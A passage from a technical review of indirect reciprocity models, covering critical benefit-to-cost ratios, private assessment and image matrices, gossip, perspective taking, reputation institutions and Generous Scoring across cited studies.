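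| Like the secondary sixteen, but a bad donor who meets a good recipient stays bad | yes | 2 | 256 |
| Like the secondary sixteen, but a good donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad | yes | 3 | 256 |

The fifth row includes Shunning's rules for judging donors. Under ordinary Shunning, a donor who refuses a bad recipient gets a bad name too. If the recipient is forgiven and becomes good, the bad name passes from recipient to donor, and it disappears when its holder next helps a good recipient. Forgiving the recipient therefore raises the share of good people from one half to nearly all, but it also raises the critical ratio from 1 to 2.

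### Quick recovery against a low threshold

The leading eight have the lowest possible critical ratio, but they do not recover from errors fastest. Murase and Hilbe counted the refusals that errors cause once everybody follows a norm. In their model, intended help can fail, observers can misjudge the donor, and observers can misjudge the recipient, each with the same small probability μ.

Under the leading eight, each kind gives good people a bad name at rate μ, and the bad name lasts until the next turn as donor. At any time, a share 3μ of people is therefore bad. Donors refuse to help them, and a further share μ of intended help simply fails, so 4μ of all encounters end without help. If donors also forgive a person they have refused, a bad name lasts half as long. The bad share falls to 1.5μ and the refusals to 2.5μ:

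| Norms | Encounters without help, if each error has a probability of 1% | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leading eight | 4% | 1 |
| Leading eight with the quickest recovery | 2.5% | 2 |
| Secondary sixteen | 7% | 2 |

The first two rows show a trade-off. A short-lived bad name does less harm to people who got it by mistake, but it also deters fewer people from deliberately refusing to help. Mistakes and deliberate refusals lead to the same bad name, so the norm cannot shorten it only for people who got it by mistake.

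Norms with higher critical ratios do not always recover more quickly. The secondary sixteen do worse than the leading eight in both respects. A bad name lasts just as long under them, but people with bad names also refuse to help others, which nearly doubles the number of refusals.

In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Glaubitz and Fu (2024) varied how much attention observers pay to donors and recipients. After an encounter, observers update the donor's reputation with probability u and the recipient's otherwise. Glaubitz and Fu called a norm forgiving if a bad recipient becomes good when a good donor refuses to help, and unforgiving if the recipient stays bad.

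Under a forgiving norm, a person who never helps becomes bad whenever observers judge them as a donor, and good again when observers next judge them as a recipient. Such a person has a good name a fraction 1 − u of the time and earns (1 − u)b, while followers of the norm earn b − c. The followers earn more if

b/c > 1/u.

If observers divide their attention equally, the critical ratio is 2, as in Murase and Hilbe's model. If only one update in five concerns the donor, the ratio is 5.

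Unforgiving norms have a critical ratio close to 1 for any u, as long as errors are rare enough. If observers seldom judge donors, a donor is less likely to get a bad name but keeps it for longer. These two effects cancel, as they do when acts go unseen. Recovery from mistakes is again slower. With u = 0.2 and 1% of judgements reversed, about 5% of people have a bad name at any time under an unforgiving norm, compared with 1% under a forgiving one.

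Glaubitz and Fu then let u evolve. They compared groups that share opinions internally and differ slightly in u, and assumed that the more successful value spreads. If observers approve of a good donor who helps a bad recipient, u settles above zero. If they condemn the donor, u keeps falling once it is below a tipping point. As u falls, observers pay less attention to what donors do, the critical ratio rises without limit, and defectors take over.

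That verdict is one of the three that the leading eight's shared principles leave open, and it doesn't affect the critical ratio when errors are very rare. It can matter in the long run if it changes how closely people watch donors. The result assumes that changes in u are small and that groups mix freely for the game but gossip only among their own members.

### Games with more than two people

Much cooperation takes place in groups, where one person's contribution benefits several others who may have different reputations. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which three people each decide whether to pay 1 into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by R and divided equally among all three, including those who paid nothing.

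R differs from b/c, but the two are easy to relate. A contributor gets R/3 back, so the net cost is 1 − R/3, and the other two gain a total of 2R/3. This benefit exceeds the net cost exactly when R is greater than 1.

With three players, an assessment rule needs 12 verdicts and an action rule needs 6 entries, which makes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 norms. Wei and colleagues tested all of them with error rates of 2%. These are the numbers of stable norms under which people contribute:

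| Multiplier R | Benefit to others divided by net cost | Stable cooperative norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 656 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 250 |
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 128 |
| 1.02 | 1.03 | 24 |

The 128 norms that survive at R = 1.1 are also the most cooperative. Their followers earn more than 90% of what they would get if everybody always contributed. These norms share a principle that the researchers summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Anyone whose two partners are both good should contribute, and becomes bad by not doing so. A good person with exactly one bad partner should withhold the contribution, and stays good. These requirements fix 5 of the 12 verdicts. Each of the other 7 can be either good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms. With two players, the same principle gives the leading eight.

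Withholding a contribution because of one bad partner also hurts the good partner, but it is needed to punish free riders. A rare free rider almost always plays with two good people, and each of them sees one good partner and one bad. If they waited until both partners were bad, they would hardly ever punish anybody. Two bad partners are so rare in a cooperative population that the norm can treat that case in any way. In four-player games, Wei and colleagues again found that the most cooperative stable norms, of which there are 2,048, follow the same principle of withholding.

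(The principle is not an obvious one. The researchers also asked two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge the acts in the three-player game. The models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, much as Scoring does. Even after a hint that withholding can be justified, they seldom excused a good player for doing it when only one partner was bad.)

The 128 norms have slightly different thresholds against people who never contribute. To a close approximation, R must exceed

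1 + ⅔μG + γ(μe + μB),

where μG and μB are the probabilities that observers mistakenly assign a good or a bad name, and μe is the probability that an intended contribution fails. The factor γ is 2, 4/3, 2/3 or 0, depending on the norm. With all error rates at 2%, the threshold ranges from about 1.01 to 1.09, and it approaches 1 for all 128 norms as errors become rare. This corresponds to b > c in the donation game.

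In the two-player game, the share of good people always settles at the same value. In groups, under 12 of the 128 norms, it can settle either at a high value or at one where almost everybody is bad, if observers mistakenly assign bad reputations far more often than good ones. Under these 12 norms, a bad person struggles to regain a good reputation without two good partners. If 10% of people are good, a bad person has a good partner in one out of ten two-player games, but has two good partners in only one out of a hundred group games.

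If the share of people with good reputations falls below a tipping point between the two values, it keeps falling and contributions almost stop. The tipping point depends on the norm and the error rates but not on R, so a larger benefit does not restore good reputations.

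## When observers disagree: private assessment since 2010

The critical ratios in the previous section apply when everyone agrees on who is good and who is bad. Under private assessment, Anna may refuse to help a man she considers bad and lose her good reputation with everyone who considers him good. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, such disagreements arise because people see different encounters or misread the ones they see. The disagreements soon fade under some norms, but under others they multiply until reputations carry no information, and then no ratio of benefit to cost is high enough to sustain helping.

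### How one mistake spreads

When reputations are public, a list with one entry per person is enough to record them. Private assessment needs a table, which theorists call the image matrix, with a row for each person who judges and a column for each person they judge. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) use a three-person example in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* to illustrate how a single mistake spreads through the matrix.

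Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara all think well of one another. Anna helps Ben, but Clara misjudges the act and now considers Anna bad. When Clara next meets Anna, she refuses to help her. Anna and Ben still consider Anna good, so they now consider Clara bad for refusing.

The example can go one step further. Ben meets Clara and refuses to help her. Anna approves, since she also considers Clara bad, but Clara sees no fault in herself and condemns Ben. The image matrix is now:

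| | Opinion of Anna | Opinion of Ben | Opinion of Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | good | good | bad |
| **Ben** | good | good | bad |
| **Clara** | bad | bad | good |

One wrong entry has become four, and three people who follow the same norm have split into two hostile camps.

Whether they make up depends on the norm. Suppose Anna helps Ben again, and Clara, who considers Ben bad, sees it. Under Simple Standing, Clara approves of all help, so she thinks well of Anna again, and after a few more encounters all three are back on good terms. Under Stern Judging, Clara condemns Anna for helping a bad man, and the split lasts until somebody makes another mistake.

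### Stern Judging ends in coin tosses

In 2010 Satoshi Uchida simulated image matrices for larger populations. According to Sigmund's summary, the slightest gap in people's information was disastrous for Stern Judging, whereas most followers of Simple Standing kept agreeing about one another. Uchida and Sasaki (2013) then proved in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* that half of all opinions under Stern Judging end up good and half bad, as if people had tossed coins.

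Under Stern Judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses. If the donor helps, the observer who considers the recipient good approves and the other condemns. If the donor refuses, their verdicts are reversed. Observers who agree about the recipient also agree about the donor, unless exactly one of them makes a mistake.

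A short calculation shows where this leads when everyone watches every act. Let D be the probability that two random observers disagree about a random person, and m the probability that exactly one of two observers reverses a judgement. In the long run

D = D(1 − m) + (1 − D)m,

which gives D = 1/2 for any m above zero, however small. Now suppose that a share g of the population thinks well of a certain person. Two observers disagree about that person with probability 2g(1 − g), which never exceeds one half and reaches it only at g = 1/2. Half of the population must therefore think well of each person, whatever that person does.

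Uchida and Sasaki's proof also covers populations in which only some people see each act. Under Stern Judging, opinions then become random even if nobody misjudges an act, because people who missed it keep their old opinion of the donor. Opinions avoid becoming random only if everybody sees every act and nobody misjudges one. Failed attempts to help don't make opinions random on their own, since everyone sees the same failure.

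In one of their simulations, 99 out of 100 people watched each act, and observers reversed 1% of their judgements. Everyone started with a good reputation. After 50 encounters, people still agreed about almost everybody, but after 5,000, or about 50 turns as donor for each person, the image matrix looked random.

Donors who act on such opinions help in half of all encounters. A follower of Stern Judging therefore earns an average of (b − c)/2 over one turn as donor and one as recipient. Someone who never helps is also seen as good half the time, and earns b/2. Refusing earns c/2 more at every value of b, so Stern Judging has no critical ratio here, although it can sustain helping whenever b > c if reputations are public and errors are rare.

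### Sixteen norms against one another

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked which norms can survive in a very large population where everyone watches every act and judges it independently. Everyone is a discriminator, but deviants can use a different assessment rule, which is impossible when reputations are public. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki took each of the 16 second-order rules as the established norm and tested whether a small minority using any other rule would earn more.

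Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's method relies on what they call goodness, the share of the population that thinks well of a given person. They introduced it in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022), where they plotted image matrices for 100 people with 10% errors in both actions and judgements. Under Simple Standing and Scoring, the plots have vertical stripes because some people are popular with nearly everybody and others with hardly anybody. Under Stern Judging, everyone's goodness is close to one half and there are no clear stripes.

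Under Simple Standing, observers approve of all help. If 10% of judgements are reversed and help never fails, a donor who has just helped has a goodness of 90%, meaning that 90% of observers consider the donor good. When a donor refuses a recipient with goodness g, observers who consider the recipient good condemn the refusal and the others approve, which leaves the donor with a goodness of 0.9 − 0.8g. Refusing a recipient with a goodness of 90% reduces the donor's goodness to 18%. Refusing one with a goodness of 18% leaves the donor at about 76% rather than 90%, because a minority still considers the recipient good. Across the population, 82% of encounters end in help, compared with 90% when reputations are public.

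Only three of the 16 norms can be evolutionarily stable. One condemns every donor whatever they do, and it is stable at any ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) because its followers help only by mistake. The other two, Simple Standing and Shunning, are each stable only when b/c is between a lower and an upper limit. With 10% of judgements reversed, the limits for Simple Standing are 1.92 and 4.38. At a ratio of 3, only Simple Standing and universal condemnation are stable, and at 1.1 or 20 only universal condemnation is.

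### Why a larger benefit can undo the norm

Outright refusers do not set either limit for Simple Standing. The deviants who do are discriminators who judge a little more harshly or more kindly than everybody else. For 10% reversed judgements, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's equations give these figures for rare deviants among followers of Simple Standing:

| | How often they help | How often they receive help | They earn more than the followers if |
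|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of Simple Standing | 81.5% | 81.5% | |
| Deviants who use Scoring | 75.2% | 78.3% | b/c < 1.92 |
| Deviants who approve of everybody | 90.0% | 83.5% | b/c > 4.38 |
| Deviants who condemn everybody | 10.0% | 31.3% | b/c < 1.42 |

(Deviants who approve of everybody still refuse in 10% of encounters, because they also reverse 10% of their own judgements.)

Deviants who use Scoring condemn everyone who has refused to help, even those who had a good reason. They therefore help 6.3 percentage points less often and receive help 3.3 points less often. The saving outweighs the loss if b/c is below 6.3/3.3, or about 1.9.

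Deviants who approve of everybody give help more often, by 8.5 points, and receive it more often, by 1.9 points. Under Simple Standing, helping never damages a donor's reputation, but refusing someone the donor considers bad does so with any observer who considers that person good. Such disagreements do not arise when reputations are public. At b/c = 3, the extra help these deviants receive is worth less than the cost of the extra help they give. Raising b increases the value of the help received but not the cost of helping, and when b/c exceeds 4.38, approving of everybody yields the higher payoff.

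This is harmful because any of the other norms can invade a population of such people. Its members think equally well of everyone, so whoever helps less earns more. A higher benefit can therefore replace discriminators with people who have no defence against those who refuse to help.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki confirmed both limits in simulations of 10,000 people. However, their 16 norms do not include the oldest threat to discriminators, a person who always helps and forms no opinions. They added this rival in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, where the upper limit for Simple Standing is much lower, at 2 when errors are very rare.

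If observers reverse a small share μ of judgements, a follower of Simple Standing refuses to help in about 2μ of encounters. In half of these refusals, nearly everyone considers the recipient bad, and observers approve. In the other half, the donor has misjudged someone whom nearly everyone else considers good. Observers condemn the refusal, and the donor loses b on average as a result. For every two refusals, a discriminator therefore saves 2c and loses b compared with someone who always helps. This is why discriminating is worthwhile only if b is less than 2c.

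People who approve of everybody are less dangerous because they also misjudge good recipients now and then, and lose b just as a discriminator does. For different error rates, the equations of the two papers give these limits for Simple Standing:

| Judgements reversed | Encounters that end in help | Lower limit (Scoring) | Upper limit (approving of everybody) | Upper limit (always helping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
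| 1% | 98% | 1.06 | 26 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 90% | 1.38 | 6.4 | 2.04 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.92 | 4.38 | 2.18 |

If 10% of judgements are wrong and some people may always help, Simple Standing is stable only at ratios between 1.92 and 2.18.

### Shunning, Scoring and Stern Judging

Shunning has an even narrower range of b/c, from 5.96 to 6.43 at the same error rate. The range is widest when about 10% of judgements are wrong and shrinks as mistakes become rarer. Bad opinions accumulate even more than with public reputations, and only 11% of encounters end in help. People who condemn everybody help in 10% of encounters, so the two groups behave almost identically. Followers of Shunning have a very slightly better reputation, which is worth the cost of the extra help only if b/c is high. If b/c is higher still, deviants who use Scoring invade.

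Scoring fails exactly as it does with public reputations, because its followers don't need an opinion of the recipient to judge the donor.

Stern Judging is not stable at any benefit-to-cost ratio or error rate. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found three other norms that are indistinguishable from it because they also give everyone a goodness of one half.

### What happens to the leading eight

Six of the leading eight are third-order norms. In their second paper, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki followed both a person's goodness and that person's opinion of themselves, and tested each of the eight norms against people who always help and people who never do. The results depend mainly on how observers judge someone who helps a bad recipient:

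| Norms | A good donor helps a bad recipient | A bad donor helps a bad recipient | Help when misjudgements are rare | Stable against the two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3 (Simple Standing), L4, L7 (Staying) | good | good or bad | nearly always | if 1 < b/c < 2, as errors vanish |
| L2 (Consistent Standing), L5 | bad | good | about 80% | over a wider range, with a higher upper limit |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | bad | 50% | never |
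| L8 (Judging) | bad | bad | less than 50% | only if b/c exceeds about 5 to 10 |

Under the four norms in the first row, help brings observers back into agreement. If Anna helps Ben, observers who already considered her good approve of her, whether they think well or badly of Ben. The disadvantage is that people who always help keep an excellent reputation, which limits b/c to 2.

Under L2 and L5, observers condemn a good donor who helps someone they consider bad. This penalizes people who help everybody, and so raises the upper limit. But it also means that observers who disagree about the recipient will disagree about the donor. The disagreement stops spreading once a donor has a bad name, because observers then approve of that donor's help whatever they think of the recipient. The population ends up helping somewhat less, and its norm is harder to invade.

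L6 and L8 have no such brake. Observers condemn all help to people they consider bad, so disagreements keep passing from recipients to donors.

These ranges may still be too wide, because the test includes only two rivals. For Simple Standing with 10% of judgements reversed, people who never help succeed only if b/c is below about 1.44, but deviants who use Scoring succeed at ratios up to 1.92. Nobody has worked out the corresponding limits for the third-order norms against all rival assessment rules.

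How observers judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient also matters when reputations are continuous. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, identify this judgment as the key factor in how quickly each of the leading eight recovers from a single disagreement. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki object that this approach allows only small changes in strategy, so it cannot show whether players who never help would invade.

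Real social networks often have a weakly balanced structure, in which people are friendly within their own group and hostile to other groups, like Anna and Ben against Clara. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) takes this as a hint that Judging may have some selective advantage. The hint is weak, since hostile groups can form for many reasons unrelated to how people judge help.

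Fujimoto and Ohtsuki would like experiments to test whether people approve of a good person who helps a bad one. According to Kobe University (2026), it is also an open question whether people form reputations the way Tham and colleagues assume in their 2026 model of "dual private assessment".

### Bleaker results from simulations

Five years before Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found a stable range for Simple Standing, simulations had suggested that none of the leading eight was likely to sustain helping under private assessment. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues had followers of these norms compete with people who always help and people who never do. Most of the eight norms stopped being stable once observers sometimes misperceived acts. Even when one did evolve, help could become much rarer if errors were common. A news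 report, *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), adds that in most cases the norms did not evolve at all.

The results conflict partly because the studies use different tests. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki ask whether a rare deviant earns less than everyone else in a population so large that luck plays no part. Hilbe and colleagues simulate finite populations, where a strategy can take over by chance even if it earns slightly less. Simple Standing has only a slight advantage over always helping. With 1% of judgements reversed, b = 1.5 and c = 1, its followers earn about 0.49 from one turn in each role, and people who always help earn 0.005 less. Luck can easily outweigh this difference in a small population, and once people who always help are common, refusers can invade.

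At ratios above about 2, the stability analysis itself predicts that people who always help will displace those who follow the four norms in the first row of the table, so there is no conflict to explain, at least for those norms.

### When few people are watching

An exhaustive search by Perret and colleagues seems even more discouraging. They tested 258 strategies against one another: 256 kinds of discriminator, plus unconditional helpers and unconditional refusers. Unlike Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, they assumed that only a few people see each act, however large the population.

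Without errors, 15 cooperative strategies are stable whatever opinions people start with. Their critical ratios depend on how observers judge someone who refuses a good recipient:

| Refusal by a good donor | Refusal by a bad donor | Number of strategies | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | 4 | 1 |
| bad | good | 7 | 2 |
| good | bad | 4 | 1/(1 − h) |

In the second row, a person who never helps has a good reputation half of the time, so the threshold for b/c is 2, as for the secondary sixteen. In the third row, such a person roughly keeps their initial reputation. If h is the initial share of good opinions, they receive help a fraction h of the time without helping anyone, so b − c must exceed hb. The threshold is 2 if half of the initial opinions are good and 10 if 90% are.

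All 15 strategies approve of a good donor who helps a bad recipient, as do L1, L3, L4 and L7. When Perret and colleagues added errors, only unconditional refusal remained stable.

The contrast comes partly from how resistance is defined. Perret and colleagues count a strategy as resisting a rival even if the two earn the same, as discriminators and unconditional helpers do when nobody errs. When reputations are public and errors occur, the leading eight earn more than unconditional helpers.

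Here so few people see each act that two people's opinions of Dan usually come from different encounters and are practically independent. When Clara decides whether to help Dan, she can't predict from her own opinion of him what the observers think of him. Helping him improves her reputation by the same amount whether she considers him good or bad. She therefore does best to help everybody or nobody, which is the same problem that makes Scoring fail.

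Simple Standing shows the effect clearly. If observers reverse 1% of judgements and their opinions are independent, 91% of encounters end in help. But people who never help earn more than the followers if b/c is below 1.12, and people who always help earn more if it is above 1.12. The lower and upper limits coincide, and no stable range remains between them. (Sigmund's equations, which also assume independent opinions, give the same 91% if nobody misjudges anything but 1% of intended help fails. With public reputations it would be 99%.)

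*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) extends this to all cooperative norms, proving that none is evolutionarily stable when opinions are statistically independent. Whether cooperation is stable depends on how strongly people's opinions correlate, which depends on the norm and on who interacts with whom.

This also explains why Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found a stable range. In their model everyone watches every act, so people who follow Simple Standing mostly agree, even though they judge independently. With 1% of judgements reversed, only 2% of all opinions are bad, but if Anna considers someone bad, the chance that another person does too is 49%. Her opinion therefore helps her predict how others will judge her refusal, and discriminating can leave her better off. If hardly anybody watches each act, 9% of opinions are bad, and the chance that another person shares Anna's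 bad opinion is also 9%.

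## Gossip, perspective taking and tolerance as remedies for disagreement

Perspective taking, gossip and public institutions all make it more likely that observers judge a donor by the opinion that guided the donor's act. Other remedies change the norm so that disagreement does less harm.

### Judging a donor by the donor's own opinion

Suppose Anna refuses to help Ben because she thinks he is bad, while Clara, who is watching, thinks he is good. Clara would normally condemn the refusal, but if she takes Anna's point of view, it is justified. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) model this in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*. An observer judges by the donor's opinion of the recipient with probability E and by her own opinion otherwise. They call this empathy, though it doesn't require sympathy. Few people see each act, so opinions are independent at E = 0. At E = 1 the model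 is mathematically the same as one with public reputations.

Take Stern Judging with E = 1/2 and 2% of judgements reversed. In the long run 87.5% of opinions are good. If Anna considers Ben good, Clara adopts that view half the time, and otherwise has her own opinion of him, which is good with probability 0.875. She therefore judges Anna as the donor of a good man with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.9375, and as the donor of a bad man with probability 0.0625. Helping raises Anna's chance of a good name by

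0.96 × (0.9375 − 0.0625) = 0.84.

A good reputation brings a benefit of b, so helping is worthwhile if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds 1/0.84, or about 1.19. But if Anna considers Ben bad, Clara will probably judge her as a donor facing a bad recipient, and refusing is better for Anna at any ratio.

The same calculation for other values of E, again with 2% of judgements reversed:

| E | Stern Judging: b/c must exceed | Encounters that end in help | Simple Standing: b/c must lie between | Encounters that end in help |
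|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never stable | 50% | never stable | 88% |
| 0.1 | 5.34 | 55% | 1.14 and 1.28 | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2.16 | 65% | 1.09 and 1.48 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 88% | 1.06 and 2.16 | 96% |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 96% | 1.05 and 4.28 | 97% |
| 1 | 1.04 | 98% | 1.04 and no limit | 98% |

Perspective taking helps Stern Judging most. When errors are very rare, the norm's critical b/c ratio is 1/(2E) for E below one half and 1 for higher E, so the ratio reaches its minimum when observers take the donor's view only half the time. Simple Standing already produces plenty of help without perspective taking, but people who always help can invade it if b/c is above an upper limit, which is 1/(1 − E) when errors are very rare. A society with b/c = 5 would need E above 0.8 to keep them out.

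Perspective taking lowers the benefit-to-cost ratio at which Shunning becomes stable, to about 2 at E = 1/2, but only 4% of encounters then end in help. It makes no difference under Scoring, because observers ignore the recipient's reputation.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 people, in which strategies spread by imitation. Stern Judging produced the most help when there was much perspective taking, but Scoring produced the most when there was none. The usual ranking of norms, with Stern Judging at the top, therefore depends on people agreeing or allowing for their disagreements.

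Under Stern Judging, whether people learn to take another's view depends on how often they do so at the start. When errors are very rare and b/c is above 2, the equations of Radzvilavicius and colleagues imply that the rate of perspective taking (E) settles at 1 − c/b if it starts above c/b. At b/c = 5, E ends up at 0.8 if it starts above 0.2 and falls to zero if it starts lower. Under Simple Standing, unconditional helpers spread as E rises, which makes perspective taking less worthwhile. E eventually falls to zero, and people who never help can take over.

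Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021) themselves also raise a practical objection in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*. Working out what someone else thinks takes effort, and donors can lie about their own opinions. Anna could refuse to help anyone and claim to have a low opinion of them all.

### How much gossip is enough

Gossip brings opinions together before anyone acts on them. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) adds a period of gossip after each round of private observation. In each round of gossip, everybody asks a randomly chosen peer about each member of the population and adopts the peer's opinion. This adds no new information about what people did, and on average the share of good opinions stays the same. But after T rounds in a population of N, disagreement is multiplied by e^(−τ),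 where τ = T/N.

Gossip has the same effect as perspective taking with E = 1 − e^(−τ), so the table above also applies to gossip. It applies as well if people consult a single source instead of one another. If each person consults the source with probability s, then E = s², the probability that the donor and the observer have both consulted it.

For Stern Judging, Kawakatsu and colleagues derived two conditions. The ratio b/c must exceed the threshold for public reputations,

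r* = 1/((1 − 2μ)(1 − μe)),

and, writing r for b/c, the amount of gossip must exceed

τ* = ln[(2 − r/(r − 1/(2(1 − μ)))) × r/(r − r*)].

When errors are very rare, the second condition reduces to τ* = ln(2r/(2r − 1)). With 2% of judgements reversed and no failed help, the full formula requires:

| b/c | τ* | Rounds of gossip among 100 people | Chance of consulting a single source |
|---|---|---|---|
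| 1.2 | 0.68 | 68 | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 46 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 32 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 20 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.11 | 11 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5 | 23% |

A higher benefit can thus make up for too little gossip, but no amount of gossip lowers the critical ratio below r*, which is 1.04 here. The values in the third column grow with the population. At b/c = 3, a hundred people need 20 rounds and a thousand need about 200. With a single source, a 42% chance of consulting it is enough for a population of any size.

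All this assumes that people pass on opinions faithfully. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that biased gossip can help or hinder cooperation, depending on whether it favours good or bad reports and how strong the bias is.

### One condition for public and private opinions

In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe showed that it does not matter how people come to agree. They may gossip, watch the same events or read the same ratings. For second-order norms, the error rate and two probabilities are enough to determine stability: the share h of good opinions, and the chance hG that another person considers Ben good if Anna does. These also determine hB, the chance that another person considers Ben good if Anna considers him bad, because the two ways of disagreeing must be equally common:

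h(1 − hG) = (1 − h)hB.

Their test compares what Anna gains by helping someone she considers good, and someone she considers bad, with the cost. For Stern Judging it gives

b/c > 1/((1 − 2μ)(2hG − 1)),

provided that hB is no more than one half, and for Simple Standing

1/((1 − 2μ)hG) < b/c < 1/((1 − 2μ)hB).

With public reputations, hG = 1 and hB = 0. Both norms then have a threshold of 1/(1 − 2μ), and Simple Standing no longer has an upper limit. With independent opinions, hG and hB both equal h, so the two limits for Simple Standing are equal.

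If everybody watches every act but judges it independently, hG is one half under Stern Judging. This makes the denominator zero, so no benefit-to-cost ratio was high enough in that case. For Simple Standing with rare errors, hG is close to 1 and hB is close to one half, and the formula gives the same range, from 1 to 2, that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found with a different method.

Murase and Hilbe suggest that the difficulty of keeping opinions aligned may limit the size of groups in which reputation can sustain helping. The gossip model supports this if people learn only from peers, but gives it less support if they share a common source of information. The test also covers only deviants who act differently, so people who judge differently, perhaps in a way that agrees better with their neighbours, might still invade.

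### Institutions, strict and tolerant

An institution can publish reputations for everyone to use. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin model an institution with several members, who form separate opinions of each person. A strict institution publishes a good reputation only if all members consider the person good, and a tolerant one does so if at least one member does. An institution with a single member is the standard model of public reputations.

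An institution usually needs only two members to get nearly all the benefit, but how strict it should be depends on the norm. In simulations with b/c = 5 and 2% errors, strict institutions worked best under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, while tolerant ones worked best under Scoring and Shunning. Under Scoring and Shunning, a single bad recipient can start a chain of refusals, and tolerance breaks that chain.

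Suppose that, under Scoring, each of an institution's two members judges a different act by the same donor and reverses 2% of judgements. A tolerant institution condemns the donor only if both members disapprove, much as in Berger's tolerant scoring. Discriminators then earn more than people who never help if b/c is above about 1.04, and more than people who always help if it is below about 26. With only one member, there would be no range of b/c in which discriminators earned more than both. However, the model includes only these three strategies. At b/c = 5, a donor who ignored reputations and refused about one recipient in eleven would earn slightly more than the discriminators, because the institution would rarely condemn that donor.

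Strictness has a different effect under Stern Judging. If both members judge by the recipient's published reputation, a person who never helps has to be lucky twice to get a good rating. The critical ratio against such people falls from 1.04 to less than 1.01, although the share of encounters in which people help also falls, from 98% to 96%. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that people can come to rely on an institution without being forced to, since those who use its ratings have fewer disagreements and tend to earn more.

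Several institutions may be worse than one. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) examines a population divided into circles that gossip only among themselves. It reports that average reputations fall quickly as the number of circles increases, which can destabilise Stern Judging and Shunning. Under Stern Judging, members of each circle agree about one another, but their opinions of outsiders are no better than chance. With K circles of equal size and very rare errors, b/c must then exceed (K + 1)/2 to deter people who never help, which is 1.5 for two circles and 2 for three. The population can tolerate more circles if people interact mainly within their own.

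Simple Standing resists people who never help, however many circles there are. But at the benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 in the paper's example, people who always help do better than discriminators when there are many circles, because opinions are then nearly independent.

### Generous Scoring

Disagreements about Ben cannot cause disagreements about Anna if observers ignore Ben's reputation when they judge her, as they do under Scoring and its forgiving variant, Generous Scoring. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, named Generous Scoring after Generous Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that also forgives some refusals, but in repeated dealings between two people.

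Suppose observers approve of all help and forgive a refusal with probability f. After reversals, a helper has a good name with probability 1 − μ and a refuser with probability μ + (1 − 2μ)f. Helping therefore raises the chance of a good name by (1 − 2μ)(1 − f), and each good opinion is worth b. The expected return on helping equals its cost if

(1 − 2μ)(1 − f)b = c,

which gives

f = 1 − c/((1 − 2μ)b).

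Now consider a deviant who helps in any share x of encounters, by whatever rule. Each percentage point added to x costs 0.01c and brings in extra help worth exactly 0.01c. The deviant's average payoff from one turn in each role is

(1 − μ)b − c,

from which x has dropped out. Take b = 3, c = 1 and 2% of judgements reversed. Observers must forgive 65% of refusals. Someone who always helps has a good name 98% of the time and earns 3 × 0.98 − 1 = 1.94. Someone who never helps has a good name 64.7% of the time and earns 3 × 0.647, which is also 1.94. The residents help in 97% of encounters and earn 2 × 0.97 = 1.94.

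The norm is a Nash equilibrium because nobody can gain by deviating, but the tie also means that it isn't evolutionarily stable. People who forgive more or less than the formula requires can become more common by chance, and once this shifts the average amount of forgiveness, the tie breaks. It is then best never to help if people forgive too much, and best to help everybody if they forgive too little.

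A change in b/c has the same effect if people don't adjust. Observers who forgive 65% of refusals create a tie at b/c = 3. At 2.5, helping brings back only 83% of its cost, and nobody should help. For each ratio there is one right amount of forgiveness (again with 2% of judgements reversed):

| b/c | Refusals to forgive | Encounters that end in help |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 94% |
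| 2 | 48% | 96% |
| 3 | 65% | 97% |
| 5 | 79% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 98% |

The critical ratio is 1/(1 − 2μ), where f reaches zero and Generous Scoring becomes plain Scoring. Above this ratio, a good reputation becomes more valuable as b rises, so observers can be more lenient and still make helping worth its cost. *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* describes a similar tendency in a group game, where populations adopted more relaxed standards of judgement as expected payoffs rose.

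Schmid and colleagues also solved the case of a small group, in which the same two people may meet again and remember each other correctly. If there are n people, any two who have met will meet again with probability δ, and observers misread other people's acts with probability μ, the critical ratio for Generous Scoring is

(1/δ + n − 2)/(1 + (n − 2)(1 − 2μ)).

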